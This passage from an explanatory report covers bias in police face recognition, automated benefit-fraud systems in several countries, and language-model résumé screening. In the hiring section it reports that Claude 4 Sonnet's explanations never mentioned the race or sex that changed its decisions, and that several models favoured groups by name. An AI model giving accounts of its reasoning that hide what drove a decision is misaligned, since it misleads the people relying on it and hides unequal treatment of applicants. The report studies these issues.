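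A false match puts someone in the database at risk, not the person in the picture, though the two are usually of the same sex and ethnic group. The National Physical Laboratory estimated how often people from each group would be wrongly listed as the first candidate if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests, at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men would be the subject of about 7 percent of searches but make up 27 percent of the wrong first candidates. For White men, the shares would be 69 and 29 percent.

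### What the police knew, and when

NIST had published its findings two years before the upgrade, so none of this fits the first of the four degrees, harm that nobody could easily foresee. The first reported test of the new software came in 2022, when it was already in use. As far as the public record shows, nobody had looked for the harm before then.

The Home Office's own 2022 tests showed seven times as many correct matches as the previous version, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The department responded to this warning by commissioning the independent test in the winter of 2023. But it was also working to increase the number of face searches "significantly", and searches continued while the laboratory ran the test.

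In September 2024 police leaders learned from the laboratory's review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the order the following month because forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. In documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

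The reversal belongs to the fourth degree, harm that the people in charge knew about and tolerated. The council had a measure that reduced the problem and gave it up to get more leads. This could happen without anyone wanting Black women to appear on more lists.

Whether that was a reasonable trade depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. Out of every 1,000 searches, 420 that used to return a possible match now returned none. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 would remove 324 of 326 wrong results per 1,000 searches for people not in the database, and lose only 24 correct matches per 1,000 searches for people who were. If police searches gave similar results, most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong person. But a strict threshold would lose more correct matches when pictures are blurred, and the forces may have had real cases in mind. Wilding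 and Boffey don't report how many of the lost leads were correct. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, told them that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

The Home Office and the police refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they were using in late 2025. But the Home Office wrote that at the operational setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99 percent of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where Black women had at least 99 wrong results per 1,000 searches. The department's statement that the software is more likely to list some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances" therefore seems too mild.

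The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police leaders had learned of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, had learned of the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee forces locally, complained that nobody had told the affected communities either. Intent therefore varied from person to person, since a constable who ran a search in early 2025 may have known nothing about a bias that the national leadership had discussed and accepted.

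### Whether officers catch the mistakes

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must compare the faces, and the police must look for other evidence before they act. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. The APCC (2025) accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design".

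The Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine these checks, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. According to a summary by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, they found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks. The police did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which about 216,000, or 74 percent, returned at least one possible match that somebody had to confirm or reject.

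The missing records weaken the defence that no one has been harmed, because a police force that does not log a search cannot later trace a mistake to it. Checking the software's matches is also hard. The software picks the faces that look most like the suspect from millions of photographs, so even the wrong ones look convincing, and experiments have found that people often follow a machine's advice when it is wrong.

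An American case shows how several people can fail to catch a false match. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, for a theft of watches that he had not committed. He spent about 30 hours in custody. Software had matched a poor image from the shop's camera to an old driving licence photograph of him. Detectives had then shown six photographs, including his, to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked him out. Her choice was not independent of the software's match, since Williams was in the line-up only because the software had found that he resembled the man in the video. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face search alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

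### The replacement and the new safeguards

In December 2025 the Home Office announced that it had bought a new algorithm and would test it in police work early in 2026. Another Home Office *Summary* (2025) describes how the laboratory tested an Idemia algorithm, apparently the replacement, for a new national face-matching service. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promised that forces could start using the new algorithm "from next year", more than two years after police leaders learned of the bias. Meanwhile Cognitec had released several newer versions of its software, and Biometric Update noted that the police database was still running the 2020 version.

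The department now describes the new algorithm as "without bias". It had earlier claimed only that police can use it at settings where the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The old software also had such a setting, at 0.85, and forces rejected a stricter threshold because it returned too few leads. The new algorithm will be an improvement if, at a similar setting, it still finds enough of the right people in poor pictures to give forces less reason to lower the threshold again.

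The November announcement also included a law on when police may use face recognition, a binding code of practice, and a requirement for independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog will oversee the technology and, in extreme cases, will be able to ask a court to stop a force from using it. The testing requirement would have changed little in October 2024, when police leaders had already read the results of an independent test. A watchdog that received the same results could have challenged the decision to lower the threshold at the time, instead of learning about it from the press a year later.

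## What went wrong when governments automated the search for benefit fraud?

In the Netherlands, Australia and Sweden, governments let software help decide whom to suspect of benefit fraud, or even who owed money. An officer still has to make an arrest before a mistaken face search can put someone in a cell, but a benefits office can do harm just by sending a letter that stops a payment or demands money back. The recipient usually has to prove the letter wrong. The errors had different causes in each country, as did the official silence that followed.

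### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high earners to 96 percent for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents often have to repay some of the money. From 2011 the tax authority, which runs the benefit, worked increasingly hard to catch cheats. Pressure to do so grew in 2013 because of the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

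That year the authority began using a "risk classification model". *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes it in detail. The program learned from past applications known to be correct or incorrect. It compared each new application with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the nursery, and produced a score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they could not see which indicators had raised the score.

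One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so this model received the sensitive trait directly, unlike the hospital software, which never received a patient's race. The head of the benefits office said that foreign citizenship raised the score, though never enough to cause a check on its own. Foreigners qualify for the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence and used citizenship, a poor proxy, instead. The regulator ruled that this use of citizenship was discriminatory because the office had no objective justification for treating applicants differently by nationality.

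Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, so it did not penalise people for having dual nationality, contrary to many accounts. The benefits office had unlawfully kept records of second nationalities, but the model did not use them. The office dropped the citizenship indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because it was discriminatory.

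The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. According to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022), people of foreign descent were eight times as likely as people of Dutch descent to be selected for further checks in 2014. They were also seven times as likely to get the label "intentional/gross negligence", and still five times as likely in 2018. These figures do not show how much of the gap came from the citizenship indicator. Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, so other indicators, or the officials themselves, must have contributed. The institute treated its figures as grounds to suspect discrimination, so Dutch law required the tax authority to show in each case that it had not discriminated.

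A high score led at first to a delayed payment and a request for documents, but the recovery rules made the consequences disastrous. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a missing signature, or a late payment of the parents' own share, was enough for the office to reclaim everything a family had received. If officials had labelled the parents as fraudsters and the debt exceeded €3,000, the office presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parents could not repay in instalments.

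Suppose a nursery costs €15,000 a year. A poor family receives 96 percent of this, or €14,400, and pays the remaining €600 itself. If it pays €100 too little of its own share, the office can demand the full €14,400 at once. A rich family that makes the same mistake has to return only the €5,000 or so that it received. The same rule therefore costs the poor family almost three times as much. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection. According to Amnesty International, this gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were true.

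Families lost their homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The National Ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families as early as 2017, but the affair only became a public scandal in 2018. A parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The state promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the unlawful use of nationality data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

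The office said it had built the model to help parents. Its head explained that catching mistakes before the money went out would spare families large repayments later, and that may well have been the purpose. The government also told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept when only one of the two answers about citizenship raised the score.

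### Debts by arithmetic in Australia and Michigan

Australia's scheme, which the public came to call "Robodebt", needed no machine learning. It compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office. The welfare agency used fortnightly figures, while the tax office mostly had annual ones. The software therefore divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

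Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The worker truthfully reports no earnings in those fortnights and receives A$500 in each. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
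| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| "Overpayment" | A$0 | A$450 |

The software calculates a debt of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, although the worker owes nothing. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same annual income of A$26,000, so nobody can tell the two apart from that figure alone. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people who move on and off benefits often have irregular earnings.

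The agency first asked people to confirm or correct their income. Those who did not reply, or could no longer find payslips from years before, could receive a debt based on the average. Officials had used averaging before, but usually as one clue for a person to investigate. Under Robodebt the government removed most of that investigation and required the people it accused to do the rest themselves.

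Robodebt sent people notices that they owed money, which was false for anyone like the worker in the example. Many believed the notices, which carried the authority of the state, and paid. Robodebt was therefore a case of deception by effect as well as unfair treatment, even though it used form letters rather than a chatbot.

Recipients began comparing their letters online at the end of 2016, under the slogan #NotMyDebt. The government defended the scheme for almost three more years, until it conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It announced refunds the next year. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019, and that some went without food or died by suicide. In June 2026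 a judge approved A$475 million in further compensation for about 125,000 claimants, because an earlier settlement of A$112 million did not account for what a Royal Commission later uncovered. The scheme was meant to recover money, but it has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total.

Michigan had made a similar mistake with unemployment insurance. From October 2013 to August 2015 its system, MiDAS, issued findings of fraud without a human decision. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, which produced the same kind of false discrepancy as in Australia. It also sent questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount. When the state reviewed the cases, it found that 85 percent of about 40,000 fully automated findings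 were wrong, as were 44 percent of about 22,600 findings in which staff had taken some part. The state agreed in 2022 to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

### Sweden's secret scores

In Sweden, journalists obtained a record of what happened to the people whom the software selected, which most investigations of this kind lack. The Social Insurance Agency had used machine learning since 2013 to pick out claims for temporary parental allowance, which pays parents who stay home with a sick child. The agency would not release its data, but its independent supervisor, the ISF, had obtained figures for a critical report in 2018. The ISF gave them to the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*.

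The figures covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random group can be used to estimate how often all parents make mistakes, including those the model would never have flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* compared the two groups.

| Comparison | Likelihood of selection | Likelihood of a wrong flag when the claim had no mistakes |
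|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | over 1.5 times | over 1.7 times |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish | nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| Below median income, compared with above | 2.97 times | over 3 times |
| No university degree, compared with a degree | over 3.3 times | over 3 times |

The result is clearest for women. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, and the model was slightly less likely to be right when it flagged a woman than when it flagged a man. The agency therefore cannot justify the extra checks on women by claiming that they make more mistakes.

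Two measures of the model's accuracy give opposite results for people of foreign background. When the model flagged them, it was right 1.2 times as often as when it flagged people of Swedish background. A model can do this and still wrongly flag far more of them. Suppose it flags 250 people from one group, of whom 60 have made a mistake, and 100 from an equally large group, of whom 20 have. It is right about 24 percent of those flagged in the first group and 20 percent in the second, but it leads to investigations of 190 blameless people in the first and 80 in the second. An agency that looked only at its success rate would conclude that it was being lenient with the first group. In Sweden, the random sample is evidence against that conclusion, because people of foreign background made up a larger share of those flagged than of those who made mistakes. The same was true of people on low incomes.

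The model selected only about one applicant in 190, so the chance of a wrong flag was small for everyone. But an investigation could delay money that a family needed for rent or food. Because the agency kept the model's inputs secret, nobody outside it can say what caused the differences. The data are from 2017, and the agency refused to release newer data.

Sweden's label for fraud was also flawed. The agency estimated that deliberate cheating in this one benefit cost it 800 million kronor a year. To get this figure, it checked a random sample of claims and counted every claim with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without asking whether the parent had meant it. The agency would not explain why it had chosen two days. Lighthouse Reports calculated that this rule classified nearly a quarter of the faulty claims as intentional, and that a four-day threshold would have reduced the share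 to just over 6 percent.

The journalists published their findings in November 2024, and the Swedish data protection authority opened an inspection in June 2025. The agency stopped using the model during the inspection, and the authority closed the case in November 2025 without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI law, and had no plans to bring it back because it now received data on absences directly from employers. Those data seem like a better tool, because an employer's record that a parent was at work on a day claimed for a sick child is evidence about that parent, whereas a risk score is based mostly on how other people behaved.

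### How much officials knew

Some agencies never tested their fraud models for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam said it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. The need for a test should have been obvious in Rotterdam, where the model's inputs included age, sex, marital status and language skills. Global Voices' *Undertones* describes how being a woman, a parent or a speaker of several languages could raise a person's score. Both cases belong to the second of the four degrees, harm that nobody looked for. Other agencies showed that such testing was possible. Amsterdam tested its own model and then shelved it, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions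 found in an internal assessment in February 2024 that its fraud software treated people differently by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* lists several warnings that Sweden received. A government committee warned of "citizen profiling" in 2016, the supervisor's report followed in 2018, and the agency's own data protection officer questioned the system's legality in a 2020 note. The agency rejected the supervisor's methods, then wrote its own fairness procedure. Under the procedure's first test, a group's share of the people selected could almost double before the agency had to look further. The model passed when the journalists applied the procedure to the 2017 data.

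Anders Viseth, who oversaw the agency's fraud algorithm, said being investigated was no disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision. The agency also said its models found more errors than random checks would, and that openness would help cheats. The concern about cheats has some merit for the inputs, but it is a much weaker reason to hide how often the model flags women, since hardly anyone can use that information to cheat. The agency even refused to hand over figures it had already published in its annual reports.

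The Dutch risk model's worse treatment of foreigners may have been unintended, but some of the discrimination came from ordinary database searches that officials chose to run. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, according to Amnesty International. An official advisory committee concluded that the benefits office had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and gone beyond them.

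The tax authority then gave its regulator false information. In July 2017 it wrote that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The benefits office withdrew these statements only in April 2019, so the regulator had a wrong answer to its question for almost two years. In December 2021 the government acknowledged in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the information had been incorrect. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, went further, saying the tax authority had misled his staff several times. Whoever wrote the first letter may not have known what the model contained.

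Robodebt is the worst of the three by this measure. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet left out this advice, and officials also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. Scott Morrison, the future prime minister, had brought the proposal to cabinet as social services minister. He rejected the Commission's criticism of him and said his department had told him no new law was needed. Although a minister may have been badly advised, the departments had the lawyers' advice in their files and cannot claim the problem was unforeseeable. Whatever they intended at the start, they kept sending the notices after people inside and outside government had told them what was wrong.

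### Ban the profiling or repair it?

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) argues that risk profiling cannot be fixed and calls for a ban on it in social security, policing and migration, even where a person makes the final decision. It draws on 133 academic publications and defines risk profiling as any estimate of how likely a person or group is to break a rule.

Amnesty International argues that records of past fraud reflect whom officials chose to investigate, and that they often count honest mistakes as fraud, as Sweden's did. Removing nationality or sex from the data does not help much, because proxies for them remain. Amnesty also objects to the practice in principle. Even if a group does make more mistakes, investigating one of its members for that reason treats that person as a suspect because of what others did. Human review cannot prevent this, because the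 unequal treatment happens when the software picks the name, before anyone reviews the case.

The argument about data is strong, and the Swedish and Dutch cases support it. The argument from principle is rather broad. It would also apply to tax inspectors and customs officers, who choose whom to check by their resemblance to past offenders, and few people think they should all stop. Amnesty International answers that the stakes are higher when a person's income or liberty is involved, and that a group already under more suspicion than others should not have to face even more.

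Supporters of repairing the models rather than banning them can argue that a ban would put more blameless people through an investigation. Suppose random checks find a mistake in 20 of every 100 claims, and a good model finds one in 40 of every 100 it selects. To find 1,000 mistakes, an agency would need 5,000 random checks, 4,000 of them on blameless people. With the model, it would need 2,500 checks, 1,500 of them on blameless people. A ban would spread the burden more evenly but make it heavier overall, unless the agency accepted finding fewer mistakes.

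This defence works only if the model is that much better than chance, and the agencies have offered little evidence that theirs are. Sweden's agency said that its models beat random selection but withheld its newer results. Sennay Ghebreab, a professor of artificial intelligence, helped lead the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism's inquiry into profiling. He says in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that research has found random sampling to be at least as effective. The result probably depends on the benefit and the model. An agency can test its own model by checking some claims at random and comparing the results with the model's, as Sweden did in 2017.

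A ban would also leave some of the worst harm untouched. If the Dutch office had chosen families by lottery, it would have picked fewer foreigners, but a family with one missing signature would still have had to repay its entire allowance. Australia's main fault was a false calculation, and choosing fairly whom to investigate would not have corrected it. Both countries needed rules that kept repayment demands in proportion to the mistake and required officials to prove a debt before collecting it.

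The State Commission took a position between the two in May 2026. It called on the Dutch government to halt its current profiling, use random or complete checks instead, and resume only if it could show that a system worked and did not discriminate. This fits the evidence better than a permanent ban, because it puts the burden of proof on the agency, which has the data, rather than on the parents it investigates. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that the commission conceded a halt would seriously affect the agencies. The government has shown little willingness to adopt even a milder measure. Within two weeks the home affairs minister had declined to make the commission's discrimination test, a self-assessment for public bodies, compulsory, according to DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's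 push* (2026). Parliament had voted for every public service provider to use it.

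## Do hiring algorithms and language models treat applicants unequally?

Like benefits offices with thousands of claims, many employers with thousands of applications use software to choose which files a person reads closely. Amazon trained its abandoned recruiting tool on its own past applicants, but an employer today can skip this training and ask a general language model, in ordinary English, whether a candidate should get an interview based on their résumé. Researchers can give the same model the same instruction, so they can test it without the employer's permission. They have found unequal treatment in both directions, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the instruction.

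### Identical résumés, different names

A paired test uses two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the applicant's name. If, over many pairs, applications from Emily get more interview invitations than otherwise identical ones from Lakisha, the names must account for the difference.

Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which applications with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In a later experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer.

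Gao and colleagues repeated the later experiment with fourteen language models in place of the employers. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs, one with a White name and one with a Black name. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. Only pairs with two different answers count towards the gap, which is the number of pairs where only the White-named candidate got a yes, minus the number where only the Black-named candidate did, divided by the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from May 2023, those numbers were 953 and 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

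The researchers used McNemar's test, (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), to check whether chance could explain the difference. The result was 186. If names made no difference, it would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

A name signals race, but it also hints at education, income and citizenship, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They added other clues to their résumés, including club memberships and languages, and then checked whether four models could identify the intended group. The models almost always identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but identified the White versions only 8 percent of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A test meant to compare Black and White applicants may therefore compare a Black applicant with someone whose race the model has not identified.

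Paired tests also miss any harm that comes from real differences between applicants. Suppose a program marks down everyone with a gap in employment. It will pass the test because it treats identical résumés the same, whatever the names. But it may still reject people who took time off for cancer treatment more often than other applicants. Paired tests detect unequal treatment, not the unequal results that are the basis of a disparate impact claim.

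### Which groups do the models favour?

Two widely cited studies from 2024 found that models disadvantaged groups that human employers have also disadvantaged. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their closeness to a job description. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, these models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1 percent of cases. That figure does not measure how many places a woman lost in the ranking. Hofmann and colleagues varied dialect instead of names, and found that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. Instructing the models to be fair hid this bias without removing it.

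Gao and colleagues found bias in the opposite direction in most of the newer models they tested. The table gives the callback gaps for six of these models in percentage points.

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
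| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | no clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no clear gap | no clear gap |

Of the thirteen models released in 2024 or later, seven favoured Black names by margins that are very unlikely to be due to chance. Two more favoured Black names by margins that could be due to chance, given the number of tests. Four showed no clear preference, and none favoured White names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train prejudice out of the models first overcorrected and then brought the gap close to zero. OpenAI's models fit that explanation, since the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 in favour of Black names in 2024, and to nothing measurable in 2026. But the panel contains only one model from 2023, and the researchers did not examine how any developer had trained its models. If their explanation is right, the new preference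 is an unintended result of trying to correct the old one, and a White or male applicant who loses an interview because of it has as much reason to complain as any other applicant who is treated unequally.

Averages can also hide effects on smaller groups. In a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. A test that compared only Black with White applicants, or only women with men, could miss the lower scores for Black men.

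The task also affects the results. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries instead of choosing whom to interview. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and had every model assess each version both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. Average salaries were 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. One of the five models came from DeepSeek, which also developed a model that favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test. Differences by race were less consistent.

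Much of this pay gap came from adjectives. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", because letters of recommendation tend to describe men and women in those terms. A follow-up with 300 résumés and four models varied the wording and the applicant's identity separately. Wording associated with men raised the pay estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where the effect of identity was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The rest resembles the effect of the verbs that Amazon's tool rewarded, so an employer could delete every name and the wording would still affect the estimate.

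Most of this research is on race and sex in the United States, and there is less evidence on other traits. Glazko and colleagues found in 2024 that adding a disability-related award to a résumé lowered GPT-4's ranking of it. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites two Indian studies with conflicting results. One found that dominant-caste names were shortlisted more often. The other swapped names in interview transcripts and detected no significant effect of caste, sex or region.

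### Why a model can pass a simple test and fail a realistic one

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first tested models on real résumés from people in information technology. They changed the names and told the models not to discriminate, using four versions of that instruction that ranged from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The gaps between groups were close to zero, as earlier researchers had found.

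They then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. The résumés and warnings against bias stayed the same. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates for an open model called Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 percent to 11 percent, in favour of Black candidates. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 percent. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

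The size of the gap was hard to predict. When Karvonen and Marks had the commercial models reason step by step before answering, the racial gap disappeared, but it came back when they added an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. The gap stayed about the same when they edited Meta's page to remove phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which had seemed a likely cause.

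A stricter standard can increase the effect of a small preference. Suppose a model adds two points out of 100 to the score of every candidate from one group. If the pass mark is 50 and 1 in 100 of their résumés falls within two points below it, the preference changes one result in 100. If the pass mark is 80 and 10 in 100 fall within two points below that, it changes ten. This could explain why selective hiring produces a larger gap, but Karvonen and Marks did not test it. It cannot explain why a description of the company also produces a larger gap, or why the preference can change direction. The direction may depend on which habits from the training text and which of the developer's later corrections a particular prompt triggers, but no experiment described here has isolated the cause.

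The model's explanations did not reveal the bias. The researchers identified 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the explanations mentioned either. A recruiter who relied on these explanations would be misled about why the candidate was rejected and would find nothing to object to.

The most effective fix changed the model internally. A language model represents text as a long list of numbers, v. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists separately for texts that signalled Black and White people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They then replaced v with v − (v·u − b)u, where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If Black candidates average 4 along this direction and White candidates average 2, every candidate moves to 3. They did the same for sex.

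The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percent in every setting, and usually below 1 percent. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was a college, such as Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black. General knowledge scores fell by less than half a point for two of the four models and by 3.7 points for the worst affected. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit only to open models, whose internal numbers anyone can change. An employer that rents a closed model has to depend on the developer to make the edit.

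Even the realistic version left out a detailed job description, and it covered only Black and White, male and female candidates. The commercial models tested have since been replaced, so the exact percentages may no longer apply. The experiment still gives good reason to distrust findings of little or no bias when the prompt contains few details, including the near-zero gaps that Gao and colleagues found for some newer models. Their prompt gave little more than the firm, job title and location, and didn't allow the models to reason before answering.

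A small average gap can also hide many decisions that changed with the candidate's name. In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 matched pairs, about 15 percent of the total. Roughly 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name, and the published gap of three points reflects only the difference between those two numbers. If they had been equal, the gap would have been zero even if the model had still given different answers in just as many pairs.

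Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar problem when one language model passes its work to another. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés with different names on them. The facts stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, those decisions were unstable in both directions, which an audit of group averages might miss. Some apparent effects of a name may also be noise. *Can AI Judge You?* cites an audit in which ties and the order of the candidates mattered about as much as their demographic group.

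### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software for managing staff, including a recruiting service, and says more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Outsiders cannot test its screening tools the way they can test a public chatbot, and the main attempt to find out whether the tools discriminate is a lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and was rejected every time. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against him or anyone else.

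Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), relaying Reuters in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs say points to automated screening. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff and so reproduces old biases, which the company disputes. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, and the plaintiffs argue that software could have used it as a proxy for race. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, a link to Morehouse or Howard helped candidates, but the experiment tested different models on a different task, so it is not evidence about Workday's tools.

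One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday's defence is that employers make the decisions and can switch such features off or ignore them. The company also told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That does not rule out disparate impact, which the hospital software had without any data on race.

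In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims against Workday but let the disparate impact claims proceed, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). She accepted the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Workday may be liable under this theory if its AI does the scoring or ranking itself, but it is no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet if its software only applies criteria the employer chose.

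Workday lost several arguments in 2026, all about which claims could go forward. On 6 March, Lin held that the federal law against age discrimination allows job applicants, not just employees, to sue over disparate impact. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that she later refused to let Workday appeal this question in the middle of the case. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that on 22 June she also allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She let one plaintiff argue that the software can use medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for illness, but dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, which the plaintiff had added without the court's permission.

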